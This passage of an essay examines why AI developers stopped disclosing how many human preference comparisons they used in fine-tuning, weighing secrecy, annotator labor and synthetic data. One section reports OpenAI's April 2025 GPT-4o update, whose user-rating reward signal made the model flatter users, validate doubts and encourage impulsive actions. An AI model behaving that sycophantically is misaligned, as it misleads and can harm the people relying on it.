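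Even so, a change of method can't explain why Meta left out its total number of human comparisons. It gave each category's share of the comparisons to two decimal places, which normally requires knowing the underlying counts. Meta could also have reported human and other comparisons separately, as it had for Llama 2.

There is no sign that human judgments had become unimportant when OpenAI stopped reporting a figure. It stopped with GPT-4, only a year after InstructGPT, and still described RLHF as the way it fine-tuned the model, although it had added some synthetic comparisons by then.

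The explanation fits recent models better. Chalkidis notes that Mistral limited this part of training for Magistral, its reasoning model, to problems with verifiable solutions. A model trained that way might need few or no human comparisons.

### What users' ratings add

OpenAI also collects another kind of human judgment through its products. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

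In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

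A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the user signal gives them 0 and 1. The frank answer wins by 1.0 to 0.9 if the user signal has a weight of 0.2, but the flattering answer wins by 1.2 to 1.0 if the weight rises to 0.5. The judgments are the same in both cases, and so is the number of comparisons behind the primary signal.

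An exact count would no longer show how much influence annotators had on a model's behavior. OpenAI didn't say what its primary signal was or how much of it came from paid comparisons.

A thumbs-down also isn't a comparison, because the user judges only one response. But before a launch, OpenAI tests updates on a small number of users and looks at which responses they prefer when shown them side by side. Those choices have the same form as an annotator's comparisons, though the users are unpaid and follow no guidelines. A company that trained on such choices would have to decide whether to include them in its total.

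### System cards and routine practice

Many later releases came with system cards instead of research papers. System cards concentrate on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Chalkidis found that recent documents discuss alignment mainly in connection with evaluations and red teaming. A document without a methods section has no obvious place to report the number of comparisons.

The switch from research papers to system cards can't explain why developers first stopped giving the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4 report ran to 98 pages and included a detailed account of how the company predicted the model's performance from much smaller ones. Llama 3 had a full research paper with a table of preference data. Either document could have included the number of comparisons. The switch may also be a result of secrecy, since a company that doesn't want to describe its methods has good reason to publish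 a system card instead of a paper.

Chalkidis also suggests that developers may have had nothing new to report about human feedback. The foreword to Lambert's textbook describes a similar pattern, in which a technique becomes standard at a few companies and gets a paragraph in a paper, then the people who built it move on. It says writing the technique up properly "wasn't anyone's job".

That could explain why developers no longer describe how annotators choose between two responses. It is a less convincing explanation for why they omit the size of the dataset, which changes with every model even when the method doesn't. Meta also published the average number of turns and tokens in Llama 3's comparisons, though these averages are no more novel than the total number of comparisons.

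### Are developers hiding their annotators?

Chalkidis calls this missing information "labor obfuscation" and argues that it hides how much the models depend on human work and makes it harder to hold companies responsible for working conditions. Researchers on two early projects described their annotators as mostly under 35 and highly educated. In later documents, developers don't explain how they hire or train annotators. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource this work worldwide, mainly to poorer countries, but developers don't acknowledge this in the surveyed documents.

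Many companies disclose nothing about their annotators or the number of comparisons they collected. They could be hiding poor working conditions, but general secrecy would also explain the gaps. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and hardware too, and those have nothing to do with how annotators are treated.

Llama 2 is a better test because Meta published so much about it. The paper gives the largest count of human comparisons from any major developer, but not the number of annotators. Meta may have left that number out to avoid scrutiny of working conditions. If so, wanting to avoid that scrutiny doesn't necessarily lead a company to hide the number of comparisons.

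For Llama 3, Meta gave a count of its synthetic coding examples but withheld the number of comparisons and most details about annotators. This fits the argument that developers were hiding human labor better than the argument that they were protecting training recipes. However, Meta also withheld the total number of fine-tuning examples, most of which a model had written. It wouldn't have needed to withhold that total to hide human work, but might have done so to protect its training recipe.

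The contrast with earlier projects is also less sharp than Chalkidis suggests. The survey says most early annotators were based in the US, but it also mentions one project whose annotators mostly lived in Southeast Asia or the US. Developers had therefore disclosed some use of overseas workers before disclosure declined.

Companies may still care about scrutiny. Omissions can also hide labor without anyone intending it, since readers who see no mention of annotators may assume there weren't any. Finding a developer that described its annotators' pay and location but withheld the number of comparisons would help separate the motives, because competition could explain that choice but a wish to hide labor couldn't.

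### Have developers been buying fewer comparisons?

The missing figures don't show why leading developers stopped giving them, because a developer that had stopped using human comparisons could publish the same document as one that had bought 10 million.

Some evidence suggests that companies have kept buying preference comparisons. Interconnects quotes Scialom in 2024 as wanting to spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. Anthropic's Claude 4 document and Meta's CharacterFlywheel paper also suggest that collection continued in 2025 and 2026. In its January 2026 court filing, xAI wrote that fine-tuning data requires "more direct human involvement" than pretraining data. None of these sources gives a quantity that can be compared with Llama 2's.

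Other evidence suggests that developers may have replaced human comparisons with synthetic data. NVIDIA used a large amount of synthetic data in place of human preferences for its Nemotron model in 2024, although Interconnects reported that people generally didn't consider the model as strong as Llama 3.1. The models that generate and judge such data have improved a great deal since then.

Even reliable figures for spending on annotators wouldn't show how many comparisons they made, because the time per comparison can vary. At five minutes per comparison, Llama 2's last batch would have taken about 20,800 hours. If annotators instead spent an hour on each comparison, checking long pieces of code or expert work, the same hours would produce only 20,800 comparisons, a twelfth as many.

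The number of comparisons could also rise without extra spending. If 2% of a product's 100 million users each chose once between two responses, the company would have 2 million comparisons, more than Meta bought for Llama 2.

### What outsiders lose, and the case for secrecy

Without newer totals, people outside the largest companies have to plan from old figures or guess, as Meta once did. Lambert's usual rule of thumb was that a developer needs about 10,000 good written instructions and 100,000 preferences. That fits the scale of the InstructGPT-era papers, but by 2024 he thought that scale felt "antiquated".

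Without these figures, researchers also can't tell how much of a new model's improvement came from more human comparisons and how much from better methods. Anyone interested in annotators' working conditions loses a way to estimate the total hours worked, which is the number of comparisons multiplied by the average time each one took.

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need to know a model's built-in assumptions to predict where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. The total number of preference comparisons wouldn't reveal such gaps, but a breakdown by topic and language might. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in the California case, argues more broadly that large companies control access to information the public needs about how AI systems work.

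The best argument for secrecy is that good data is expensive, and companies may invest less in it if rivals can benefit for free. LawAI, a legal research institute, says companies have a legitimate interest in protecting a hard-won competitive edge. A total alone can also mislead, because it doesn't show what was counted, how hard the task was or how much weight the judgments had in training.

xAI went further and argued that details about datasets are useful only to competitors, since consumers care about how well a model performs. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But a count of comparisons is a more technical detail than most, and it probably matters more to researchers than to someone choosing a chatbot.

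Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general descriptions of their data under the California law without suing. A broad range for the number of preference comparisons might be a similar compromise, but even a range could reveal useful information. Scialom's team would have gained a lot from knowing whether OpenAI's number was closer to 100,000 or 10 million.
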